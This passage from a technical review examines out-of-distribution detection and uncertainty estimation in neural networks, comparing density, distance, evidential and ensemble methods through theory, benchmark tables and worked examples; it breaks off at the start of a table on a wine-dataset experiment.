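The densities gave no advantage on these images, and the natural posterior network ranked CIFAR-10 inputs almost backwards when scored by mutual information. Mutual information mostly follows the total evidence when every Dirichlet parameter is at least 1, so the unfamiliar images probably received more evidence than the familiar ones. With differential entropy as the score, the network's CIFAR-10 average was 63.0%. The backwards ranking conflicts with the 2021 results on house numbers, but Charpentier and colleagues had searched over flow types and latent dimensions for those results, so the failure may depend on the settings.

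Shen and colleagues conclude that density models may perform poorly even at moderate dimensionality. Their table can't establish this, because the two density networks differ in more than dimension. However, Charpentier and colleagues observed in 2020 that too many latent dimensions hurt performance.

The experiment that Shen and colleagues offer in support shows a different problem, feature collapse. They trained a posterior network with two latent dimensions so that they could plot the features and the uncertainty together. Density is easy to estimate in two dimensions, and the flow worked as intended, with low uncertainty around the training features and high uncertainty in the empty regions. But the encoder had placed the OOD images among the training features, where no density model could have separated them.

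An encoder with few output dimensions therefore has to discard most of what distinguishes one image from another, but with many dimensions the density is harder to estimate, and the pseudo-counts become tiny unless the developer rescales them. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Posterior Network* (2020) had already recommended that the paper discuss the limitations of using encoders and flows in place of an ordinary classifier.

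The encoder has much less to discard when the inputs have only two dimensions. Shen and colleagues found that both density networks separated regions with training data from empty ones on artificial two-dimensional data, but belief matching did not.

### What a guarantee far from the data requires

The 2021 paper by Charpentier and colleagues proves that evidence vanishes for almost any input x as one multiplies it by a growing factor δ. The argument has two parts:

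- A ReLU encoder eventually computes an affine function V(δx) + a, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem about overconfidence. If the rows of V are independent, Vx is nonzero for almost every x, so the features move off to infinity along a straight line.
- The density has bounded slope, so it must vanish at infinity. If it kept returning to some height h, each of those points would have a surrounding ball of fixed size with density above h/2. Infinitely many such balls would contain more than the total probability of one.

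The published proof of the second part instead assumes that the density has a finite integral along the line. Normalisation over the whole latent space doesn't guarantee this, but the bounded slope is enough to prove the second part without this assumption. The densities of Gaussian mixtures and radial flows also tend to zero at infinity.

The theorem doesn't rule out feature collapse. The earlier network that keeps x₁ and ignores x₂ meets the theorem's condition, because its matrix V = (1, 0) has a single nonzero row. Yet the input (1, 1000) has the same feature as (1, 0), so it gets the same evidence. The evidence does become small when (1, 1000) is multiplied by a large enough factor, because that makes x₁ extreme. To guarantee low evidence for every distant input, the encoder must also satisfy the lower Lipschitz bound, so that distant inputs get distant features.

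The experiments reflect this difference. When Charpentier and colleagues fed the CIFAR-10 network images with pixel values up to 255 instead of 1, which is close to the scaling in the theorem, total evidence detected them with a score of 99.3%. The score was 77.7% for ordinary pictures of house numbers, which stay within the normal pixel range. The 2021 paper also acknowledges that a network trained to classify shapes will probably miss a change of colour if its latent space doesn't represent colour.

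Later work combines evidence with the remedies for collapse. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (February 2026) is a recent example. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) describes DAEDL, which keeps the usual evidential structure but changes how the outputs become Dirichlet parameters and adds a feature density. The density comes from Gaussian discriminant analysis, as in Mukhoti and colleagues' method, so there is no flow to train. DAEDL also applies spectral normalisation to the encoder to make such a simple density meaningful. But the stated purpose of the normalisation is to limit feature distance by input distance, and this upper bound alone doesn't rule out collapse.

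## Being far in feature space and being out of distribution are different properties

An input from a new class can land among the training features, often because of feature collapse. An in-distribution input can also land far from them. Even without collapse, distance would not be an ideal score, because the best ranking of inputs also depends on where the OOD data lie, and in-distribution data contain no information about that.

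### The likelihood ratio

Flagging the inputs near a point x catches OOD inputs in proportion to their density there, p_ood(x), and causes false alarms in proportion to the training density, p_id(x). To catch as many OOD inputs as possible for a given number of false alarms, a detector should start with the inputs that have the highest ratio

r(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), the ratio of the two input densities gives the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate, so no other score can have a higher AUROC. Paplhám and colleagues point out that this ratio doesn't depend on the labels or the loss, so it is a different quantity from regret.

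Converting the ratio r into a probability also requires α, the share of OOD inputs among all inputs the system receives. The probability that x is OOD is αr / (αr + 1 − α), which is about 9% when r = 10 and α = 1%. Changing α doesn't change how inputs rank by this probability.

### When training density is enough

Feature-density methods estimate p_id but not p_ood. According to *FLatS* (2023), most distance-based detectors in effect assume that OOD data are spread uniformly. The table shows how much this assumption matters when the training data follow a standard normal distribution.

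| OOD data | The ratio rises with | AUROC of low training density | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | Distance from 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 2 | Distance from 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Normal, mean 2, standard deviation 1 | x | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | Closeness to 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

In the first two rows, training density alone gives the ideal ranking. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the general condition for this. Points with equal training density must also have equal OOD density, and the ratio of OOD to training density must fall as training density rises.

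The third row breaks this condition. The ratio is exp(2x − 2), so an input at −3 has a ratio of 0.0003 and is almost certainly familiar, yet its training density is very low. In the fourth row, the OOD inputs cluster where training density is highest, so using low density to detect them ranks the two groups almost backwards. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) uses this kind of example to explain why density models fitted to the pixels of CIFAR-10 give house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own test images. One explanation is that the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values but vary less.

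A change of coordinates can also make uniform OOD data non-uniform, although it leaves the ratio unchanged. Järve and colleagues hypothesise that some transformation can always make the OOD data uniform, but finding it would require knowing the OOD distribution.

A more accurate density model can be a worse detector. In the third row, a model that wrongly puts the mean of the training data at −3 has an AUROC of 0.92, while the correct model has 0.86. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found the same pattern in real features. They fitted the Gaussians used to compute Mahalanobis distance to the features of an ImageNet network, then gradually replaced the covariance with the identity matrix. The fit to familiar images got worse, while detection of OOD images steadily improved.

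Järve and colleagues found mostly the opposite on small photographs. They trained a diffusion model, a flexible density model, on the features of a CIFAR-10 network. Its density had an AUROC of 87.3% on near-OOD images and 91.7% on far-OOD images, compared with 69.2% and 75.4% for a single Gaussian. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, however, the Gaussian did better, with 70.9% and 77.2% compared with the diffusion model's 52.2% and 63.8%. They suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly tuned for 200 classes.

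### What familiar data alone can teach

Suppose the OOD data have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 2 or −2. The training data are the same in both cases, but the best score is x in the first case and −x in the second. The best score on average over the two cases is distance from 0, because it best detects an equal mixture of both kinds of OOD data. Distance from 0 ranks inputs in the same order as low training density. It gives an AUROC of 0.86 in both cases, while the best score for each case gives 0.92. Density is therefore a sensible compromise here, but no amount of training data can close the gap.

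Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 conference paper that studied this limit in general. They call OOD detection learnable if one method, trained only on familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the sample grows. The same guaranteed rate must hold for every combination of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration. Whether this is possible depends on which combinations those are:

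- If all combinations are allowed, OOD detection is not learnable, because the two distributions can overlap.
- If the distributions never overlap, it can still be unlearnable. For detectors built from fully connected networks, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.
- If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, it is learnable, as measured by expected loss, exactly when a compatibility condition holds.

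Digital images satisfy the finiteness condition, but this gives little practical assurance. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible 32×32 colour images with 256 levels per value. A detector could memorise the in-distribution images and flag everything else, but its training data would have to include nearly all the in-distribution images.

Fang and colleagues conclude that no detector should be expected to work universally, but that detection is learnable for images when the OOD images differ clearly in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this theory is too pessimistic, since OOD detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which, unlike uniform learnability, doesn't require a single rate in all cases. This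 relaxation can't help in the example with means of 2 and −2, because the training data are the same in both cases at every sample size.

### What a classifier has no reason to learn

The examples so far assume that the detector sees the whole input. A detector based on a classifier sees only the features that the classifier computes, and Li and colleagues argue that this makes the problem worse. Their argument has four steps:

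1. Training rewards a classifier for features that separate its own classes and for nothing else.
2. A new class may share those features and differ from the training classes only in features that the network never learned.
3. Its features then overlap with familiar ones, so no score computed from them can separate the two, whether it uses distances, densities or logits.
4. Even when the network has learned the right features, which ones matter depends on the OOD data, which are unknown during training.

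They conclude that distance methods measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training, while softmax methods measure how uncertain the network's label prediction is. Neither method tests whether the input came from a different distribution.

The first two steps show that failure is possible, but not that it is common. Although training does not reward extra features, a network may still learn many of them by accident. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often new classes overlap with familiar ones.

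In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), where it reached 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. This setup favoured the argument, because telling cats from airplanes and trucks requires little knowledge of animals, and a network that also had to recognise horses and deer might well have learned more. But the failure can also occur when the new class doesn't resemble a training class. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, with a spread of confidence that matched that of real trucks.

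### Detectors built with hindsight

Li and colleagues measured how much of the error comes from the features themselves, using four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained a linear classifier on both familiar and OOD features, then tested it on new examples of each. They call this classifier an oracle, since a detector would not normally have OOD examples to train on. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups on difficult OOD sets such as ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from ImageNet-21K whose content does not overlap with the 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% as irreducible error for every feature-based method.

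Li and colleagues describe the oracle as a proxy for the best possible performance, and it is not a strict upper bound. A linear classifier misses any difference that is not a shift in some direction. In the fourth row of the table above, it could only rank inputs by x or −x, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, while ranking them by closeness to 0 gives 0.94. A detector with a curved boundary may therefore avoid some of the error that Li and colleagues call irreducible.

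They also tested whether Mahalanobis distance fails because it includes too many irrelevant directions. They applied principal component analysis to the familiar and OOD features together and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed almost the whole gap to the oracle, so their features already contained the useful information, but the irrelevant directions had obscured it in the ordinary distance.

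The gain depended on knowing the OOD set in advance. In one of the transformers, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD significantly worsened detection of textures and of photographs of plants and animals. Methods for finding the irrelevant directions from familiar data alone, such as relative Mahalanobis distance, helped the two residual networks but gave the transformers a negligible gain or a loss.

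Softmax scores also fail where the features overlap, and they are too low for familiar images that could correctly have several labels. When Li and colleagues tried to separate such images from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The networks made the opposite error on striped textures. They were as confident about these as about familiar images, and detection was close to chance.

Better estimates of epistemic uncertainty would not solve this either. A network trained on unlimited photographs of airplanes, dogs and trucks could learn the exact label probabilities for those classes, but it would still never have seen a cat. When Li and colleagues gave a network with these three classes a Bayesian output layer, its OOD detection got worse as the training set grew.

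### Supplying the missing density

One response is to train on outliers that stand in for the unknown OOD data. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that an ideal binary classifier trained to separate familiar images from such outliers ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio between the two distributions. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies this idea to the features of individual pixels. It uses stand-in outliers because the true OOD distribution would have to cover every class outside the training set.

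Zhang and Wischik show that several methods proposed to fix density scores are also likelihood ratios, each with a different stand-in for p_ood. The stand-in may be a model of images in general, a model limited to small patches, or a density based on how far an image can be compressed. In relative Mahalanobis distance, the stand-in is the overall Gaussian.

Familiar data alone are not enough for this approach, which also needs outliers in training. Its success depends on which outliers are chosen, as it does for prior networks. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "other", made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the third class but did not do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

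Training on outliers can also make the classifier less accurate. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give every class equal probability on a separate set of photographs. This improved detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. But accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, such as through blur or noise, because the network had learned to make uncertain predictions on a wide range of images.

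### Larger pretrained networks

Networks trained on more varied images are more likely to learn the features that a narrow classifier misses. For ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues set the softmax threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of OOD images that also passed. It was 77% for a standard ResNet-50 and 56% for the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a vast set of unlabelled images. Using the largest logit instead of softmax confidence lowered DINOv2's rate to 45%. The oracle's irreducible error on DINOv2's features was still above 5%, and the best ordinary detector performed much worse than the oracle.

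Part of the improvement comes from pretraining on classes that are later treated as new. Across 54 models, detection generally rose with ImageNet accuracy, but it jumped for the best models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD photographs. Those classes were missing from the classifier's final labels but present in the pretraining data. This pretraining is useful in practice because many inputs will resemble something in a large dataset. It helps less with inputs that are rare in any dataset.

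Recent detectors that use CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, also still make errors. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 91.8% with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, and 84.2% with the two reversed. On NINCO, the cleaned set of OOD photographs for ImageNet, the CLIP method scored 84.2%. In the tests by Järve and colleagues, nearest-neighbour distance reached 89.7% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with an ordinary ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-10.

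### Near and far results on OpenOOD

With OpenOOD, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, researchers can compare scores on the same trained networks. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, that Järve and colleagues reported in 2025 for ResNet-18 networks. The softmax score includes temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant to improve calibration.

| Training set | OOD group | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
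|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.1 | 87.5 | 89.8 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.9 | 81.1 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 83.7 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.0 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 78.7 | 79.7 | 82.9 | 82.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 90.8 | 91.1 | 88.1 | 93.2 |

Nearest-neighbour distance beats softmax confidence by 2 to 4 points on all three far-OOD groups. On near-OOD images, it does better only for CIFAR-10 and is 2 points worse on ImageNet. This fits the argument about shared features, since distance should help most when the new images look unlike the training classes. But the differences are small, and relative Mahalanobis distance does worse than softmax confidence even on the far-OOD images for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues also found no method that is always best.

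These numbers probably overstate how well the methods work. Järve and colleagues chose these methods because they ranked near the top of the benchmark, so weaker distance scores, such as plain Mahalanobis distance, don't appear. The benchmark also lets developers tune a method on a small set of OOD images. For CIFAR-10, these images come from 20 classes of TinyImageNet, and the remaining TinyImageNet classes are part of the near-OOD test. This is stricter than the practice in earlier studies, which often tuned on the test images themselves, but it still gives the detector some information about the kind of OOD data to expect.

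### How the training task changes what is detectable

If a classifier learns only what its labels require, changing the labels should change which shifts it can detect. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. They trained networks of the same design on the same fetal ultrasound images with four different sets of labels: the part of the body shown (abdomen, brain, femur or thorax), the model of the scanner, the type of image, and the mother's body mass index group. For each set of labels, they trained networks with eight uncertainty methods and five random starts per method, for a total of 160 networks. The methods included DUQ and DDU, which use distance and density in feature space respectively, and softmax entropy, dropout and a lightweight ensemble.

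One kind of shift changed image quality but not anatomy, with images from another site or from clinics in Africa with less advanced scanners. For almost every method, networks trained to recognise the scanner detected this shift best, although a hospital would normally use the network that recognises anatomy. Wong and colleagues suggest that training a network to tell scanners apart makes it sensitive to texture and noise.

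The other kind of shift introduced views of the fetus outside the four training classes. The anatomy networks did best by far when these views came from the same source as the training images. The scanner networks were slightly better when the views came from the other site, perhaps because some of those images were taken with different probes or settings.

Because only the labels differed, this is direct evidence for the first step in Li and colleagues' argument. It also suggests a partial remedy of running a second network trained on a task sensitive to the expected shift. That requires an extra forward pass and some idea of which shift to expect. The scanner networks were also worse than the anatomy networks at deciding when the anatomy classifier should abstain.

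### Which differences should count

Every new image differs from the training images in some way, so a detector needs a rule for which differences matter. Li and colleagues give the example of a training set split evenly between dogs and cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. Each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the set and each cat breed 5%, so a density model that captures the breeds will assign a typical dog a density 100 times lower than a typical cat's. This helps with finding rare breeds, but a model meant to find animals that are neither dogs nor cats should ignore breed.

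Zhang and Wischik propose a narrower task. Developers would name a second distribution and ask whether an input came from it or from the training distribution, without trying to define what makes content new. This makes the likelihood ratio well defined, but it gives up a general detector of unfamiliar inputs. Low density would remain a reasonable test for outliers, meaning inputs that are rare under the training distribution, whatever their source.

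Whether a result counts as a failure can depend on how "out of distribution" is defined. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A softmax confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted 95.6% of pairs drawn from image captions, so it did not detect the new source. But the caption pairs have the same three possible labels, so under the convention that Zhang and colleagues apply to blurry images of dogs, they are in distribution and accepting them was correct.

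## Being unfamiliar and being wrong are different properties

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, including cats and dogs, and receives the four images in this table. The last three columns show whether each signal would flag the image if it worked as intended.

| Image | Familiar? | Answer | High softmax entropy | High vacuity | Low feature density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | Yes | "Cat" (right) | No | No | No |
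| Tiny animal that people call a cat as often as a dog | Yes | "Cat" (wrong) | Yes | Depends on the loss | No |
| Pencil sketch of a cat | No | "Cat" (right) | Not if the network is confident | Possibly | Yes |
| Photograph of a fox | No | "Dog" (wrong) | Not if the network is confident | Possibly | Yes |

Feature density flags the sketch and the fox, which is correct if the aim is to find unfamiliar images. If the aim is to find wrong answers, it wrongly flags the sketch and misses the ambiguous animal. Softmax entropy finds the ambiguous animal but can miss the fox. Vacuity for the ambiguous animal depends on the loss. Some evidential losses lead the network to split a large amount of evidence evenly between cat and dog, which gives low vacuity, while Sensoy and colleagues' original penalty removes most of that evidence, which raises vacuity. Ordinary evidential training doesn't guarantee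 either high or low vacuity for the sketch and the fox. All three signals can also miss an ordinary photograph of a cat that the network confidently calls a dog.

### Measuring regret with many labels per image

Regret, the avoidable part of a prediction's expected loss, depends on the true label probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues estimated these from images that many people had labelled. CIFAR-10H has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so if 45 of 50 people chose "cat" for an image, the estimated probability of a cat was 0.9. The researchers also used eight datasets from the DCIC collection, which covers subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs with several guesses of each person's age.

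The annotators' answers only approximate the truth, since several people can make the same mistake. Regret measured this way also includes every avoidable error, whether from too little data, an unsuitable network or poor optimisation.

The size of the regret depends on the loss. If the true probability of a cat is 0.9 and a two-class network predicts 0.55, the regret is 0.29 under logarithmic loss and 0.245 under squared error (the Brier loss). Under 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the regret is zero, because the network still picks the more likely class.

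Paplhám and colleagues test an uncertainty score by accepting the least uncertain inputs first and plotting the average regret of the accepted inputs against coverage. They rescale the area under this curve so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is a random one. They compared fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, using the implementations in Hofman and colleagues' *probly* package and mostly its published checkpoints. They used each method's own epistemic estimate, which was vacuity for the evidential and posterior networks and low feature density for DDU.

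The next table gives the rank correlation between the ranking of methods by regret and their ranking on other tasks.

| Task compared with regret | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD detection | 0.18 | Not tested | 0.64 |
| Far-OOD detection | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

With fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Random variation in training doesn't explain the low values on CIFAR-10H, because regret rankings from different random seeds correlated at 0.93 there. The choice of loss affects the results. These figures use logarithmic loss (absolute error for ages), and with the other two losses the correlation between regret and OOD detection on CIFAR-10H was between 0.22 and 0.53. So a good result on an OOD benchmark is weak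 evidence that a method can find its own avoidable errors.

### Where the single-pass methods rank

The table shows CIFAR-10H results for four single-pass methods and an ensemble of five networks, with each method's rank among all fourteen methods in brackets. Lower is better in the two regret columns. The active-learning column gives average test accuracy while the method was used to choose which images to label.

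| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Active learning | Regret, log loss | Regret, 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 86.1% (5) | 89.1% (6) | 80.7% (3) | 0.153 (1) | 0.093 (2) |
| Posterior network | 83.7% (6) | 88.8% (7) | 70.8% (12) | 0.576 (13) | 0.155 (3) |
| SNGP | 81.6% (12) | 85.2% (11) | 73.1% (10) | 0.370 (3) | 0.888 (11) |
| DDU | 89.9% (2) | 93.5% (1) | 67.3% (13) | 0.438 (5) | 0.089 (1) |
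| Deep ensemble | 90.2% (1) | 92.9% (2) | 83.1% (1) | 0.478 (8) | 0.347 (6) |

The evidential network ordered its inputs by log-loss regret better than any other method. But its regret area before rescaling was 0.81, the worst of the fourteen methods, compared with 0.11 for the best method and 0.14 for the ensemble. Rescaling removes the overall size of the regret and leaves only the quality of the ordering.

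A calculation suggests how a network can be best on one measure and worst on the other. Suppose the network assigns evidence e to the right class of a clear image and none to the other nine. The right class then gets probability (e + 1)/(e + 10), so the log-loss regret is ln((e + 10)/(e + 1)), and the vacuity is 10/(e + 10).

| Evidence | Vacuity | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
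| 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

Vacuity orders these images perfectly, but the regret exists only because the network is underconfident about correct answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same argument applies to squared error, where the evidential network ranked 13th.

DDU did well at both OOD detection and regret on CIFAR-10H. On the DCIC datasets, it had the highest average AUROC of fifteen methods, 92.1%, but ranked 14th on regret, with a score of 0.95, barely better than random. On one of these datasets, MiceBone, its AUROC was 97.4% but its regret score was 1.18, worse than random. On average over the eight datasets, posterior networks ranked fourth on regret, evidential networks sixth and SNGP tenth.

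The ranking also depended on the training labels. Those DCIC networks learned from the full distribution of annotators' answers. When Paplhám and colleagues trained on one label per image instead, the evidential network had the lowest log-loss regret score on seven of the eight datasets, up from none. On APPA-REAL, every KL penalty they tried collapsed the evidential network's predictions to equal probabilities, so they trained it without one.

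### Why each task calls for a different score

Even someone who knew every true probability would need a different score for each task. OOD detection requires the likelihood ratio, which doesn't involve the labels, while the other three tasks involve them in different ways.

Suppose people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on one image, and the network predicts 50/50. Everyone agrees that a second image shows a cat, but the network gives "cat" only 55%. The expected log losses on the two images are as follows.

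| Image | Unavoidable loss | Regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous animal | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Clear cat | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Selective prediction is meant to lower the total loss on the answers the network keeps, so it rejects the ambiguous animal first. A ranking by regret rejects the clear cat first, which makes sense if rejected images go to an expert, who can resolve the network's uncertainty about the cat but has no better answer for the ambiguous animal.

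A developer may want to limit both quantities. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score is then a weighted sum,

(1 − λ) · unavoidable loss + λ · regret

with λ between 1/2 and 1. Selective prediction corresponds to λ = 1/2 and the regret task to λ = 1.

The two tasks ranked methods almost identically on CIFAR-10H because regret made up 69% of the average loss, and total loss and regret put the images in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. The tasks can rank methods differently when a network is trained on the full distribution of annotators' labels, because more of the remaining loss is then unavoidable. On one set of tree photographs, training on these distributions lowered the correlation between the two rankings of methods from 0.98 to 0.25.

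In active learning, the value of a new label is how much it would improve the retrained network over all inputs. Suppose a rare kind of image makes up 0.1% of inputs and has a regret of 0.6, while a common kind makes up 20% and has a regret of 0.05. Removing the regret on the rare kind lowers the average loss by 0.0006, and removing it on the common kind lowers it by 0.01. Labeling the common kind is therefore more useful, although each rare image has twelve times the regret.

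Paplhám and colleagues tested this by choosing images according to their true regret, which no real system has access to. On seven DCIC datasets, standard scores from the same network, such as entropy, gave higher average accuracy than true regret did in 79 of 81 comparisons. A perfect estimate of regret would therefore look mediocre in an active-learning benchmark.

### A benchmark with known uncertainty

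Human labels provide the answer probabilities for an image, but they can't show which other answers are consistent with the training data. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built regression problems where those alternatives are known. They kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and replaced the targets with values generated from a known distribution over functions, with known noise. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of every function that could have produced the training sample. Combining the datasets with three families of functions, four patterns of noise and two patterns of data coverage gave 312 tasks.

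With squared error, their target for epistemic uncertainty at an input has two parts:

epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible functions + (their mean − the network's prediction)²

Suppose the functions that fit the data predict an average temperature of 20 °C with a variance of 0.5, and the network predicts 22 °C. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.5 + (22 − 20)² = 4.5, and most of it comes from the network's bias. An ensemble whose members all predict about 22 °C would give a very low uncertainty estimate.

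This target differs from regret, which compares the prediction with the single true function. If the true value happened to be the predicted 22 °C, the regret would be zero, even though the data didn't show that 22 °C was right. Wizgall and colleagues argue that uncertainty should reflect what the learner could have inferred from the data, so a lucky guess still counts as uncertain.

Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods by the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two best methods for both types were a variational latent Gaussian process and a version of SNGP with input-dependent noise. Evidential regression was among the worst, which they connect to the failures that Jürgens and colleagues found. For every method, the epistemic estimate matched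 the variance of the plausible functions better than it matched the full target, so the estimates largely missed the network's bias.

The regression results conflict with those on CIFAR-10H, where the evidential network came first on log-loss regret. The two evidential networks have different outputs, and the likelihood in evidential regression doesn't determine the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The targets differ too. The regression counterpart of regret is the squared distance to the single true function, and every method's estimate agreed only weakly with it in the regression benchmark. SNGP's success in that benchmark may not carry over to images, since on CIFAR-10H it ranked well on log-loss regret but came 11th under the other two losses.

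The choice of artificial functions could also favour some methods. A method ranked higher when the functions came from a distribution similar to the one it assumed, and one of the three families of functions was a Gaussian process. But the best and worst methods were the same for all three families, so this advantage doesn't explain the main result.

The benchmark also provides cleaner evidence about spectral normalisation than the earlier image experiments. Wizgall and colleagues retuned eight neural methods with spectral normalisation and, as a control, with strong weight decay, which also restrains the weights. For the four methods that compute uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalisation raised the correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11. Weight decay gave at most half that gain. Ensembles and dropout, which rely on disagreement between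 predictions, did not improve. The networks had at most four residual blocks and tabular inputs, so the size of the gain may differ for large image networks.

### Whether two estimates carry separate information

Some methods output one estimate of randomness (aleatoric uncertainty) and another of ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested how separate these estimates are by applying eighteen methods to an ImageNet network. Twelve of these produce a distribution over predictions. Average entropy gives the aleatoric estimate, and mutual information gives the epistemic one. The two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that the data accounted for a correlation of at most 0.45, and concluded that the two estimates captured the same notion of uncertainty.

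Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities can be strongly correlated too. On CIFAR-10H, the unavoidable loss and the regret had a rank correlation of 0.87, so accurate estimates of the two should also be correlated. Such a correlation is plausible for networks trained on one label per image, because single labels don't show how much people disagree about an ambiguous image. In the regression benchmark, true aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the plausible functions had a lower correlation of 0.42.

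The objection changes how to interpret a high correlation, but doesn't show that the estimates are good. On CIFAR-10H, the evidential network's two estimates had a correlation of 0.999, so they ranked the images almost identically. The correlations for SNGP, DDU and the deep ensemble were 0.64 to 0.77, below the true correlation. In the regression benchmark, the two evidential estimates had a correlation of 0.57, while SNGP's had a correlation of 0.46, much closer to the true value of 0.42.

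The most useful test is whether having both estimates leads to better decisions. Paplhám and colleagues looked for the best weighted sum of each method's two estimates and measured how far it fell short of the ideal score across all trade-offs between risk and regret. On the two DCIC datasets where the total loss and the regret clearly differed, the typical method's shortfall was only 4% and 9% smaller with both estimates than with its best single score. The other datasets provide little evidence either way, because one true score was nearly ideal for every trade-off.

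### Choosing a signal for a decision

The decision to abstain depends on the total expected loss, so a signal of ignorance alone is usually the wrong choice. On CIFAR-10H with 0/1 loss, where a selective-prediction score of 0 is perfect and 1 is random, switching from the epistemic estimate to total uncertainty improved the ensemble's score from 0.62 to 0.28 and SNGP's from 0.93 to 0.35. DDU was an exception, since its feature density scored 0.31 and its aleatoric estimate 0.34. Density can therefore be a good guide to errors on some datasets, but its near-random regret score on DCIC makes it a risky default. In the ImageNet experiments of Mucsányi and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance was the best at detecting corrupted images but could not separate right answers from wrong ones on familiar images.

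A network can also rank its errors well and still make many of them. On ImageNet, evidential and posterior networks separated their right answers from their wrong ones considerably better than the others did, but this didn't help them at abstention because they were less accurate. On CIFAR-10H, the evidential network was 90.3% accurate and the ensemble 95.9%. Even if the evidential network ranked all its errors as more uncertain than its correct answers, it would have to abstain on almost 6% of the images to match the error rate of the ensemble answering all of them.

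Entropy or ensemble disagreement is a sensible starting point for choosing which examples to label. On CIFAR-10, DDU's feature density gave an average accuracy of 67.3%, while its aleatoric estimate gave 73.3%. Mukhoti and colleagues found the opposite on digits, where density needed fewer labels than entropy. The difference may be partly because selecting for low density favours unusual photographs, whose labels teach the network little about common ones. The comparison between methods is less informative because each method retrains its own kind of network. Across 31 runs with the same kind of network, final rankings depended much more on the retrained networks' average regret than on how well their uncertainty ordered that regret.

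Density and distance are the natural choices for raising an alarm about new data, but the best method still depends on the shift. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on measurements of white wine and used red wine as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The third column below uses only red and white wines that are equally far from the training data by Mahalanobis distance.

| Method | All wines | Wines at matched distance |
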